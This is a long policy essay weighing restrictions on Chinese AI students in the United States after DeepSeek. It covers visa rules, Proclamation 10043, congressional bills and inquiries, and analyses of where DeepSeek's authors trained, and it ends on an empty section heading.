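# The case for restricting Chinese AI students in the United States after DeepSeek

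## Chinese students, US visa rules and the arrival of DeepSeek

American universities enrol more foreign students than any other country's, and China sent the most until India overtook it in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an artificial intelligence model nearly as good as the best American ones, which intensified an older debate over whether to keep admitting Chinese students. Restrictionists, who want the United States to admit fewer or no Chinese nationals for study or research, claimed that DeepSeek had drawn on know-how taken from the United States. Those in Congress wrote bills and opened inquiries. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students" (Ma and Binkley, 2025, *Marco Rubio says State Department will start to 'aggressively' revoke visas*).

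### How many students there are

The usual count comes from Open Doors, a yearly survey by the Institute of International Education (IIE). IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026) reports 254,458 Chinese students in 2025–26, about 22% of the 1,146,163 foreign students. Of the Chinese students, 114,043 were in graduate programmes and 74,594 were undergraduates. Another 61,545 were working under Optional Practical Training, which Open Doors counts as enrolment.

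The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen every year since 2019–20, when it was above 370,000. Most people in the 2025 debate quoted the 2023–24 figure of about 277,000, or 24.6% of all foreign students, reported in The Wire China's *London Deal Offers Little Solace for Chinese Students* (2025). Undergraduates account for most of the fall. Their number dropped from about 148,000 to 75,000 in six years, while the number of graduate students fell from about 137,000 to 114,000, according to *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

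Graduate students in science and engineering matter most for an argument about AI, but the data on them are less complete. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) combined several federal datasets for 2018–19 and concluded that Chinese students made up 16% of all graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at US universities, and 37% of the foreign ones. Widely cited government estimates had put the share of all STEM graduate students at 25%. Chinese graduate enrolment has shrunk since then, so the share today is probably below 16%.

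The number of Chinese doctoral students has held up better. CSET estimated that 36,000 Chinese students were working towards STEM doctorates in 2018–19. NCSES, the federal government's statistics office for science and engineering, counted about 38,000 in science and engineering in 2025, more than from any other foreign country. CSET and NCSES define the fields differently, so the small rise may not be real. Still, the number of students doing advanced research in American laboratories, the group that worries restrictionists most, seems to have changed least.

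### Visas, work permission and who decides

Most of these students hold an F visa, which is for academic study. The J visa covers exchange visitors, including visiting researchers, and the M visa covers vocational students, who hardly figure in the AI debate. F and J holders may stay for as long as their programme lasts, which is called "duration of status". In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a rule to replace this with a fixed stay of at most four years. The rule would have affected doctoral students most, because a doctorate often takes longer. Xinhua's *U.S. judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists* (2026) reported that a federal judge blocked the rule the day before it was due to start. The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026) records that the court has since cancelled it.

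Optional Practical Training, or OPT, lets a student with an F visa take a job in the United States, during the degree or after it, if the work relates directly to the subject studied. It lasts up to 12 months at each level of education, and graduates in STEM fields can add 24 more. According to Newsroom America's *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026), the university recommends the student and US Citizenship and Immigration Services, a branch of DHS, grants permission. Chinese engineers who hope to stay commonly use OPT to work between finishing a degree and getting a longer work visa. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposes to charge $70,000 for a student's initial period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one.

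The university decides whom to admit. The State Department decides who gets a visa, after an interview and background checks, and can later revoke it. The Department of Homeland Security decides whether to let the visa holder in at the border. Universities do little security vetting. Officials at several universities told the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, chaired by the Republican John Moolenaar, that they rely on the State Department's visa decision to judge whether a student poses a risk. This is why restrictionists focus so much on visas.

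### Proclamation 10043

The main standing rule against Chinese students in particular is *Proclamation 10043*, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020. It bars Chinese nationals from entering on an F or J visa for study or research above undergraduate level if they have ties to an organisation in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of putting civilian research to military use. Ties include current funding from such an organisation and past or present employment, study or research there, so a bachelor's degree from such a university is enough to bar an applicant.

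The Proclamation has wide exceptions. It exempts undergraduates, permanent residents and the spouses of US citizens, along with anyone whose field would contribute nothing to military-civil fusion and anyone whose entry serves the national interest. The State Department decides who falls under it, at its sole discretion, and the text neither names universities nor gives the test the department uses. The best-known targets are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the Chinese military that includes Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. Students from other universities seem to be affected too, since 虎嗅网 also mentions refusals of students from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which is not one of the seven.

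By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the Proclamation, according to Reuters' *U.S. cancels visas of more than 1,000 Chinese nationals deemed security risks* (2020). China called the move a violation of human rights. US officials conceded at the time that they had no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the students but suspected the universities where the students had trained, according to *Ending All Visas For Chinese Students Could Send Them Into The Arms*, an opinion piece in the conservative magazine The Federalist. The piece also puts the revocations at 3% of the 317,000 Chinese students then in the country, but the correct figure is 0.3%.

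President Biden kept the Proclamation. One graduate of Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, had delayed his American studies for a year, hoping that Biden would win and rescind it. KTVZ's *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students* reported that the new administration defended it as "narrowly targeted", affecting less than 2% of Chinese applicants. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported 1,964 refusals for fiscal year 2021. In August 2024, Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021), a regularly updated notice, still listed the rule as in effect and mentioned a few of the university's graduate students who had been affected.

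*From Ph.D. to PLA*, published in September 2025 by Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses the Biden administration of failing to enforce the Proclamation. Its evidence is that all six universities it examined had students who had come from top Chinese military and defence universities. This is suggestive but not proof, because the Proclamation allows such people in if their field is harmless, and the committee does not say how many of them should have been refused. The refusals in 2021 also show that consulates were applying the rule to some applicants. The numbers do support the more modest complaint that the Proclamation affects very few people. Nor can it directly account for most of the fall in Chinese enrolment, since most of that fall is among undergraduates, whom it exempts.

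### What DeepSeek released

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. A few weeks earlier DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, at under $6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Investors had valued American chipmakers on the assumption that better AI would need ever more of their chips. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the largest of these chipmakers, fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion in the biggest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history up to then. DeepSeek's staff also surprised Americans, who were used to seeing China's strongest AI researchers leave for American graduate schools and then work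 in American laboratories. Johnston and Zegart (2025) found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that over half of DeepSeek's researchers had trained entirely in China.

This seems to make DeepSeek an awkward example for anyone who wants to close American universities to Chinese students, since most of the people who built its models did not need to study at one. But supporters of restrictions had two broader arguments, both older than DeepSeek.

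### Security and competitiveness

The security argument concerns what students might give the Chinese state, most plainly through spying. In October 2024 federal authorities charged five Chinese graduates of the University of Michigan who had allegedly photographed military equipment while American troops were training Taiwanese forces. Lawmakers in both parties accept that Beijing has pressed some students to collect information, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Fear Brain Drain as the Trump Administration Targets Foreign Students*, but they disagree about how much restriction this justifies. The Federalist's contributor points out that five people are less than 0.002% of the Chinese students in the country at the time, and Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, told NOTUS that the overwhelming majority are not involved in such activity.

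That reply works against a charge of mass espionage, but the House Select Committee on the CCP has a stronger argument that does not depend on spying. Universities defend their Chinese students by noting that the research is "fundamental", meaning that the researchers intend to publish it anyway. The committee answers that much of the value lies in what is never published, such as raw data, failed experiments and early knowledge of where a field is heading. Someone who works in the laboratory for five years learns all this legally. If that person came from a Chinese defence university and returns to one, the Chinese military gains and prosecutors have no case to bring. The number of convictions is therefore a poor measure of the size of the problem. The same reasoning also creates a difficulty for the committee, because it makes the problem very hard to measure at all.

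The competitiveness argument applies even to students with no military ties. Its first claim is that the United States is training its chief rival's workforce. The strength of this claim depends on the stay rate, the share of foreign graduates who are still in the United States some years after their degree. The second claim is that Chinese students take places from Americans. The committee found that one university employed 1,139 Chinese graduate students and paid 402 of them from federal grants or contracts, and it called each such post a potential opportunity denied to an American. The committee has no figures on qualified Americans whom the universities turned away, so this loss remains only a possibility.

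Its best-known statistic also needs careful reading. At one university, Chinese nationals were over 20% of doctoral students and supplied 0.2% of the net tuition revenue from doctoral programmes. Fox News repeated this as 0.2% of tuition revenue, without mentioning that it covered only doctoral programmes. Universities often fund doctoral students, whereas master's students are likely to pay full price, as CSET notes. Because the statistic excludes master's students and undergraduates, it shows that Chinese doctoral students cost money, but not whether Chinese students as a whole do.

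Vice President JD Vance made a broader version of the case on the television channel Newsmax, where he rejected the idea that America has to import its talent and cited the space programme of the 1950s and 1960s as proof. NOTUS observed that Wernher von Braun, who developed the Saturn V moon rocket, was on a team of scientists the US government had brought over from Germany.

The two grounds call for different policies. If the worry is military use, the State Department can screen applicants by university, funding and field, and admit those who pass. Better vetting does nothing about the worry over a rival's workforce, because that worry applies most to brilliant machine learning students, even those with spotless records. Concern for American jobs has no particular connection to China. The proposed OPT fee would apply to every nationality, and there are 182,201 Indians on OPT, nearly three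 times the number of Chinese.

### From closer vetting to a total ban

Michael Sobolik, a former Republican congressional staffer now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, favors milder restrictions. He wants closer scrutiny of student visas, would expel anyone known to be spying or working with Chinese consulates, and is "really sympathetic" to keeping people out of sensitive STEM research, especially if they have ties to the Party or the army. But he would still admit Chinese students in general, because he thinks the United States benefits when they see a free country for themselves, as it did in the Cold War. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican from North Dakota, is worried about competitiveness but wants more Chinese graduates to stay and work in America, so that China does not benefit from their training.

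The House Select Committee on the CCP takes a middle position, at least in form. It recommends "targeted visa denials", limits on places for Chinese students in STEM graduate programmes, and restrictions on OPT for those in sensitive fields. But the denials would be broad. They would include applicants affiliated with any of 58 universities that China's defence-science agency helps to run, a group that the committee says includes Peking University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. If "affiliated" covers graduates, the proposal would shut out much of China's strongest AI talent. The committee also wants limits based on reciprocity. According to The Wire China, the number of Americans studying in China had fallen by 2024 to less than a tenth of its 2018–19 level, so strict reciprocity would leave very few places for Chinese students.

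President Trump has not consistently supported restrictions on Chinese students. In August 2025 he said the United States would allow in 600,000 of them, more than twice the number enrolled. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, responded with *Espionage 101*, whose subtitle described all 600,000 as Communist Party spies.

The furthest-reaching proposal is the Stop CCP VISAs Act, introduced by Representative Riley Moore, a Republican from West Virginia. It would end student visas for all Chinese nationals, whatever their subject, because Moore says Beijing uses them to spy on the military and steal intellectual property. The Federalist's contributor, who once held a student visa, objects that a ban would push talent towards the Communist Party, and cites Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California.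 The US government stripped Qian of his security clearance during the McCarthy years, kept him under house arrest for five years and deported him in 1955. He then became a central figure in China's missile programme. His case is a good argument against driving out scientists whom the United States has already trained, though Moore could reply that it does not justify training them in the first place.

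## The claim that DeepSeek drew on know-how taken from the United States

Six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, told the Senate that Chinese firms like DeepSeek often keep pace with Silicon Valley "because they steal our tech secrets" (Grassley, 2025, *Foreign Students and Technological Espionage*). He asked the Department of Homeland Security to end both OPT and Curricular Practical Training, which lets foreign students take work placements as part of a degree.

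Some claims in Grassley's speech have better support than others. Technology shares did fall in January, as he said, but he attributed DeepSeek's success to theft without citing a case, a document or a name. For the role of students, he relied on the Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman, an office that reviews how the immigration service works, which had warned of widespread technological espionage by Chinese nationals on campus and at work. That warning is some evidence, but Grassley did not connect it to DeepSeek. His claim that foreign STEM students often take technology jobs is well supported, since OPT exists for that purpose. His legal argument, that student visas are "solely" for study and the work permits therefore unlawful, is weaker, because a federal appeals court upheld OPT in 2022. His case most needed an example of someone who came on a student visa, took a secret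 and brought it to DeepSeek, and he gave none.

Mike Gallagher chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP before Moolenaar and then became head of defence at the software company Palantir. His August 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *Send Harvard's Chinese Students Home*, argued that it was absurd to embrace academic cooperation with a rival in the middle of an AI race. Its best-known phrase, "lock down the labs", is a quotation from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. The passages on AI do not mention DeepSeek and are based on how many Chinese people work in American laboratories. They include the figure that "nearly 40%" of top AI researchers at US institutions are of Chinese origin, which Law in Action's *Out-of-Date* reproduces from the article. Gallagher's proposals were milder than his headline. He would refuse student visas to Communist Party members and their children, and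 bar researchers affiliated with the Chinese army.

### The know-how argument

The House Select Committee's argument about what researchers learn but never publish is stronger than Grassley's or Gallagher's, and it fits AI especially well. Training a large AI model involves many small decisions about data, settings and what to do when a run goes wrong. Papers mostly report the choices that worked. Someone who helped train a model also knows which choices failed, and can save a new employer months of expensive trials. Researchers pick up this practical know-how by working beside others. One returning researcher can also teach a whole team, so a small number of returnees might matter a lot.

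AI companies believe that such knowledge exists. An article on Meta's attempts to hire leading researchers, excerpted by Law in Action, describes a handful of people who have built up "tribal knowledge". Critics of Gallagher tend to miss this. *Should the US Stop Admitting Chinese Students to our Top Universities?*, a post on the economics blog MishTalk, replied that Chinese students have no access to classified work and that China can learn the rest at international conferences. That is a reasonable answer to a fear of spying, but it doesn't address know-how, which is neither classified nor presented at conferences.

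A harder problem for the argument is that by 2025 private companies were training the strongest American models and publishing little about their methods. A doctoral student at a university learns valuable research skills, but not how OpenAI trained o1. The argument therefore applies more strongly to jobs in AI companies, including those that graduates take under OPT, than to places on degree courses. On this point Grassley chose a better target than Gallagher did, though he gave less explanation for his choice.

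### Theft, distillation and chips

In the best-known theft case in American AI, Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with technology firms in China. DeepSeek was not one of those firms. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The case shows that one well-placed person can steal valuable AI secrets, but Ding had access to the files because Google employed him. It therefore supports tighter security inside AI companies, and it supports limits on student visas only to the extent that those visas are a route for engineers into such companies.

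The House Select Committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek gives quite a different account from Grassley's of what the company took from the United States. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek staff had allegedly opened dozens of accounts under aliases to access American models. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs, and had also used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee also made an allegation about hardware, citing an estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, though half were H20s, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China when R1 came out.

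If all this is right, DeepSeek did benefit from American technology that it had no permission to use. But distillation requires an account and an internet connection, and chip smuggling requires a middleman, so neither depends on Chinese students being in the United States. Consistent with this, the committee recommended location checks on chips, security standards for AI developers, more money for enforcing export controls, and better monitoring of Chinese progress to make another surprise like DeepSeek less likely. None of these recommendations concerns students, universities or visas, although the same committee called for broad visa denials five months later.

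Theft may be a bigger worry in future than it was in DeepSeek's case. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing. He said that the leading models now give an advantage in cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model off the market, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The targets he described are again companies.

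### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

DeepSeek names its staff on its papers, so the know-how argument can be tested by looking at their backgrounds. Johnston and Zegart looked up the people named as authors on its first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that lists each author's publications and institutions. After DeepSeek released two more papers, they published an update through the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University.

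| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese affiliations only | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation, past or present | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

If the United States had barred all 271 authors from studying or doing research there, the ban could have directly affected at most 80 of them, or about 30%, according to the 2026 figures. The rest have no recorded tie to an American institution.

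The real number is probably well below that ceiling. Of the 49 authors with a US affiliation in the first study, 31 had it for one year and nine for two to four years. The other nine, out of 201 authors in all, had it for five years or more, about as long as an American doctorate takes. OpenAlex builds its histories from publications, so it may show a single year for a student who published only at the end of a long degree. But an affiliation can also be a job, so some of these people may never have held a student visa.

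Restrictionists can answer that influence matters more than headcount. The 80 authors with American ties are the most cited group in the 2026 data, with an average of 4,108 citations each. If they taught the others, their influence would be much larger than their 30% share of authors suggests. This citation average is the best evidence for the know-how argument in either study. Yet US affiliations were only slightly more common among DeepSeek's core researchers than among all authors. Of the 31 authors who appear on all five early papers, 28 had usable records, and eight of those 28 (29%) had a US affiliation.

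### Mistaken identities

The American ties themselves are also open to doubt, because OpenAlex can only infer which papers belong to the same person, and Chinese names written in Latin letters are often identical. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They found that precision, the share of papers in a person's record that really are that person's, was "not high" in any of the three. Under the name "zhang, zhiguo" they found three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belong to three different people. More recently, in *Significant errors in author information*, a post on OpenAlex's user forum, Augustyn (2026) described a record that mixed up someone who had published a paper on metal alloys with someone in biomedical research.

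When OpenAlex mistakenly merges two people's records, the combined record lists the institutions of both, so a researcher who never left China can appear to have been at an American institution. OpenAlex also sometimes splits one person's work across several records, which could hide a real stay abroad. Zhao and Chen found that 87 of their 900 Chinese scholars had more than one record.

The list of American institutions in the 2025 study suggests that merging was the bigger problem. At least ten of the 65 are hospitals, health-care groups or drug companies, including Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and Amgen. Another is ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers so that databases can tell them apart. DeepSeek's author lists include data annotators and business staff, so one or two of them may have worked at such places, but most of these affiliations more likely belong to other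 people with the same names.

Several individual cases also look wrong. Johnston and Zegart list a Wenfeng Liang, the name of DeepSeek's founder, among the people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. According to Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, Liang earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* reports that he then spent years developing trading strategies with friends he had met there. Johnston and Zegart have Zhenda Xie, one of the nine long-stay researchers, spending eight years between the University of California, Los Angeles and the optics society Optica, but Allen found that DeepSeek's Xie had studied entirely in China. They also have Ruoyu Zhang starting out in the United States, whereas College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Study?* lists two degrees from Peking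 University.

The two Hoover studies also disagree with each other. Both describe a "Key Team" of 31 people who appear on every paper, so the members should be the same. In the 2025 study, 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations, compared with ten in the 2026 study. Researchers writing papers in China are unlikely to have gained past affiliations abroad between the two studies, so the records probably changed. Some of the changes may be genuine corrections, but they make it risky to draw strong conclusions from the rise in the US share from 24% to 30%.

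Merging records would also distort the citation figures, which matters more for the restrictionist case. A merged record has both researchers' citations as well as both their institutions, so authors with American ties would look more accomplished than their colleagues even if American training had made no difference. How much of the citation gap comes from merging is unknown, and someone would need to check the records by hand before basing a visa policy on that gap.

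Allen did something close to that for a small group, searching online for 31 prominent DeepSeek researchers and finding the education of 22. One had an American doctorate, from the University of Texas at Austin, and another had been a visiting student at Stanford. Every core contributor to R1 whose education he could find had trained in China. People with public profiles are not a random sample, and some of the 22 worked on papers outside the Hoover studies, but one American degree in 22 is still far below 30%.

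Allen also checked whether know-how could have arrived indirectly, through professors who had trained in America. He identified 13 academic supervisors or mentors, eight of whom had only Chinese degrees. Three had American doctorates, and two of them were teaching at American universities. Microsoft employed four of the 13, mostly at its research laboratory in Beijing. Daya Guo, one of R1's core contributors, earned his doctorate in a joint programme between that laboratory and Sun Yat-sen University. American know-how may well have reached DeepSeek through Microsoft, and visa restrictions would not have stopped it.

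Existing restrictions may even have helped DeepSeek recruit. Five of the bachelor's degrees that Allen lists came from three of the Seven Sons of National Defense. Proclamation 10043 can bar graduates of these universities from the United States, though nobody has shown that these five wanted to go there.

### The graduates who stayed

Johnston and Zegart conclude from the DeepSeek authors who spent time in America that "those who are trained here are not retained". In their update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and a longer stay in the United States made no difference to whether they went back.

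DeepSeek's author lists can show how much the company relied on American training, but not what usually happens to Chinese students in the United States, because they include only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. If 90 of 100 Chinese graduates of American universities stayed, ten went home, and a company in Hangzhou hired two of those ten, a study of the company's staff would find two American-trained researchers and a return rate of 100%. The actual rate would be 10%, but the study would leave out the 90 who stayed.

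In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019 and had a paper that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for American companies and 40 were professors. One might have expected many more to leave, given the visa delays, the pandemic and a string of failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists during this period.

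The study probably overstates the stay rate slightly because it leaves out anyone who had already gone home by 2019, but other figures are similar. Sheehan and Zhuang put the long-run stay rate of Chinese doctoral graduates at around 90%. *Don't Push STEM Talent Out* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives 89.9% for people on temporary visas who earned computer science doctorates in 2024. That figure covers all nationalities, counts only graduates who had definite plans, and does not show where they will be in ten years. None of these figures includes master's students, who may behave differently.

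Data on how many Chinese students stay in the United States after their studies had already undercut an earlier version of this complaint. Senator Tom Cotton called it a scandal that America had trained so many of the Communist Party's "brightest minds to go back to China". CSET researchers replied in The Washington Post's *Sen. Tom Cotton suggested Chinese STEM students head home after studying* that the available evidence, including their own, suggested otherwise.

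The ten who left do give restrictionists a better example than DeepSeek, and they show that a handful of returnees can matter. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he wrote widely cited papers with some of the field's leading figures. He returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. Two of the ten started companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

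### Restriction or retention

On these numbers, a ban that had kept out all 100 researchers would have denied China ten American-trained researchers and the United States 87. Anyone who favours such a ban has to think either that each returnee does more harm than nearly nine of those who stay do good, or that those who stay are themselves a danger. Gallagher seems to lean towards the second view. He presents the large Chinese share of America's top AI researchers as a reason to lock down the labs, while Sheehan and Zhuang regard much the same people as one of America's main advantages.

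In *Trump's Crackdown on Chinese Students Ignores a Startling New Reality*, Allen and Wong Leung (2025) answered Gallagher that excluded students would instead train at home, in a university system with growing ties to the Chinese defence industry. The two analysts, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, rank China first in high-impact research in 57 of 64 critical technologies. Counts of influential papers are a rough guide to which country leads in a technology, and they omit the unpublished know-how that restrictionists care about. But DeepSeek is good evidence for the narrower claim that Chinese universities can now train people to build a model close to the best American ones.

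Both sides can cite the Hoover studies. A restrictionist can quote the line about a "one-way knowledge transfer that benefits China's AI ecosystem" and ask why America should go on supplying it. But Johnston and Zegart want the United States to "compete much more aggressively to attract, welcome, and retain" the best researchers, and to improve science teaching in its own schools. Their Stanford HAI policy brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), repeats the advice. By 2026 they were describing two separate problems: American universities train people who then leave, and China produces first-rate AI researchers who never come to the United States. Turning Chinese students away would reduce the number who leave, but mainly by reducing the number who could have stayed, and it would not address the second problem.

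## Bills and investigations in Congress

On 14 March 2025, less than eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Representative Riley Moore introduced the *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025* in the House. Its main provision would bar nationals of the People's Republic of China from receiving F, J or M visas, or the legal status that goes with them, to study or do research.

Moore's bill has no exceptions. Proclamation 10043 exempts undergraduates and people in harmless fields, but the bill would turn away an eighteen-year-old who wanted to study music. It would also turn away dissidents who are still Chinese nationals, as most are. It has no provision for students halfway through a degree, so it is unclear whether one who went home for the summer and needed a new visa could return. The ban would stop Chinese students from using an American degree to get into an American AI company, though companies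 could still hire Chinese engineers directly on work visas.

Five Republicans joined Moore in introducing the bill. PRIA's *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists 14 Republican cosponsors by September 2025. Six of them signed on between 3 and 9 June, shortly after Rubio's announcement on visas. Moolenaar is not on the list. Senator Ashley Moody of Florida introduced a companion bill on the same day as Moore's, and Congress.wiki records that it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The House bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, and wtfvote.us' *Stop CCP VISAs Act of 2025* still showed this as the latest action in mid-2026. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

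### The argument over a total ban

Moore's announcement, *Congressman Moore Introduces Stop CCP VISAs Act* (2025), cites three cases. In the first, the Michigan students photographed American and Taiwanese troops. In the second, a court in Virginia convicted a University of Minnesota student who had flown a camera drone over a naval shipyard. In the third, a court in Chicago convicted a man who had first come to the United States on a student visa. The Communist Party had told him to recruit spies to steal advanced technology.

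These cases show that a few people on student visas have done serious things, but none of the cases involves research taken from a university laboratory. The Michigan charges were for covering up the visit to the military site, according to Northwest Asian Weekly, a Seattle newspaper, although both supporters and critics of the bill often describe the case as spying. Moore also said that nearly 300,000 Chinese nationals come on student visas "every year", but that is roughly the number enrolled at any one time, and far fewer arrive in a year.

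Moody gave a better reason for having no exceptions. She said Chinese law forces citizens to help with intelligence gathering, and that those who refuse risk retaliation against themselves and their families. If that is right, a clean record is little assurance, because Beijing could pressure a student years after the visa interview. Moody called the measure "drastic" and said the Chinese law made it necessary. But the same law applies to Chinese engineers on work visas and to Chinese tourists, and the bill would cover neither group. It also matters how often Beijing uses this power over students, and the sponsors offered no estimate.

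Judy Chu, the first Chinese American woman elected to Congress, objected that many Chinese students choose the United States because its democratic values attract them, and that excluding them would make the country less innovative. John Yang, president of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, warned of racial profiling. The bill applies based on citizenship, so it would not cover Taiwanese or Chinese American students. But Yang's complaint that it portrays all Chinese students as a threat is fair, because Moody's defence of the bill depends on treating each of them as a possible agent.

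Some conservatives want a narrower rule. The former student-visa holder who cited Qian Xuesen in The Federalist also pointed to Miles Yu, who came from China on a student visa and later advised Secretary of State Mike Pompeo on China policy. In 2023, Chinese students at George Washington University founded a union free of Communist Party oversight. A total ban would keep out people like these along with any spies. The Federalist contributor would rather screen applicants more closely and deport students proven guilty of crimes.

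In *Rep. Moore's Stop CCP VISAs Act Would Halt Issuance of Student Visas*, Moore defends his bill by saying he does not remember 300,000 Soviets studying in America during the Cold War. There were not that many, but the United States did not ban Soviet students either. From 1958, the two countries exchanged small numbers of students and scholars by agreement, which is closer to the reciprocity that the House Select Committee recommends than to Moore's bill.

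### Letters to six universities

Five days after Moore introduced his bill, Moolenaar wrote to Carnegie Mellon, Purdue, Stanford, the University of Maryland, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Southern California (USC). In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Dr. Carol Folt (President of USC) On Transparency from Universities* (2025), he asked USC to list every university its Chinese students had previously attended and to say who paid their tuition, which laboratories they worked in, and how many returned to China after graduating. The universities had less than two weeks to reply.

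To show that American training flows back to China, Moolenaar cited "a study conducted by Harvard University". By his account, only 25% of Chinese graduate students intended to emigrate to the United States or another Western country, nearly half intended to stay and work for a while before going home, and another 25% planned to leave straight after graduating. The letter gives no author, title or date for the study, so readers cannot check who took part or when. Students' intentions are also a poor guide to what they do. The figures are very hard to reconcile with a measured stay rate of around 90% for Chinese doctoral graduates, though they might describe a group made up mostly of master's students.

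Purdue's reply to Moolenaar also points the other way. WFYI, a public broadcaster in Indiana, obtained the reply through a public records request. Cassel's *Congressional report cites Purdue in push for tighter limits on Chinese students* reports that, of the 296 Chinese students in the class of 2023 who told Purdue their plans, 97% had stayed in the United States. The long-run stay rate is probably lower, since graduates who went home may have been less likely to report their plans and some of those who stayed will have left since. Moolenaar had asked for this information, but the committee's later report gives no stay rates from Purdue or anyone else.

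The March letters mention AI among several sensitive fields but do not name DeepSeek. Moore's bill and announcement mention neither. *From Ph.D. to PLA*, the report that came out of the letters, mentions AI several times but never mentions DeepSeek. Grassley's speech and the committee's April 2025 report both named the company, but the April report made no recommendations about students. DeepSeek may have made Congress more receptive to restrictions, but the main documents proposing them do not use it as evidence.

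### What the committee counted

For *From Ph.D. to PLA*, the House Select Committee on the CCP compared the universities' lists with three groups of Chinese institutions. The first is the Seven Sons of National Defense. The second is another set of seven, linked to weapons manufacturers, and two universities belong to both. The third is 58 institutions that SASTIND, a Chinese defence-science agency, helps to run.

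All six American universities had students from the Seven Sons of National Defense. Stanford had students from four of the seven, while Maryland and USC had students from all of them. The number of universities represented from the group of 58 ranged from 21 at Stanford to 40 at USC. The committee's appendix counts Chinese universities rather than students, so one that had sent a single student is counted the same as one that had sent 200. The committee says that American universities admit "thousands" of people with direct military ties every year, but it gives no count. The lists it had requested covered everyone enrolled, so they could not show how many arrived in a given year.

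WFYI's documents show that Purdue was the university with 402 Chinese graduate students paid from federal money. Of these, 205 worked in engineering and 107 in science, and the committee remarks that together they could crew two destroyers. It describes all 402 as doing "sensitive research", although 90 worked outside engineering and science and Purdue said it restricts access to sensitive projects. The committee's argument depends on how many of the students came from defence-linked universities, which the committee does not report.

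Cassel notes that the report describes no confirmed case of espionage at any of the six universities, but this does not refute the committee's argument about knowledge acquired legally. André Carson, a Democrat on the committee, complained that the Republican majority had shut Democrats out of the whole investigation.

The best precedent for the committee's concern comes from the 1950s. Under a 1950 agreement, China sent tens of thousands of students, scientists and technicians to the Soviet Union, and many of them later worked on China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. This is good evidence that foreign training can help a military programme enormously. The precedent applies less well to Chinese students in America today, because Beijing sent the earlier group abroad under a state programme so that it could use their skills at home, whereas most Chinese doctoral graduates of American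 universities stay in the country.

The inquiry led universities to change their policies before Congress passed anything. Illinois told the committee in July 2025 that it would close its joint engineering institute with Zhejiang University and end its joint degrees with Chinese universities. It also cancelled six agreements that gave certain Chinese applicants priority for master's programmes. Purdue banned funding from "foreign adversary" countries, including for visiting scholars, and restricted staff travel to those countries. The committee praised both universities.

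### Does a degree from a listed university show a military tie?

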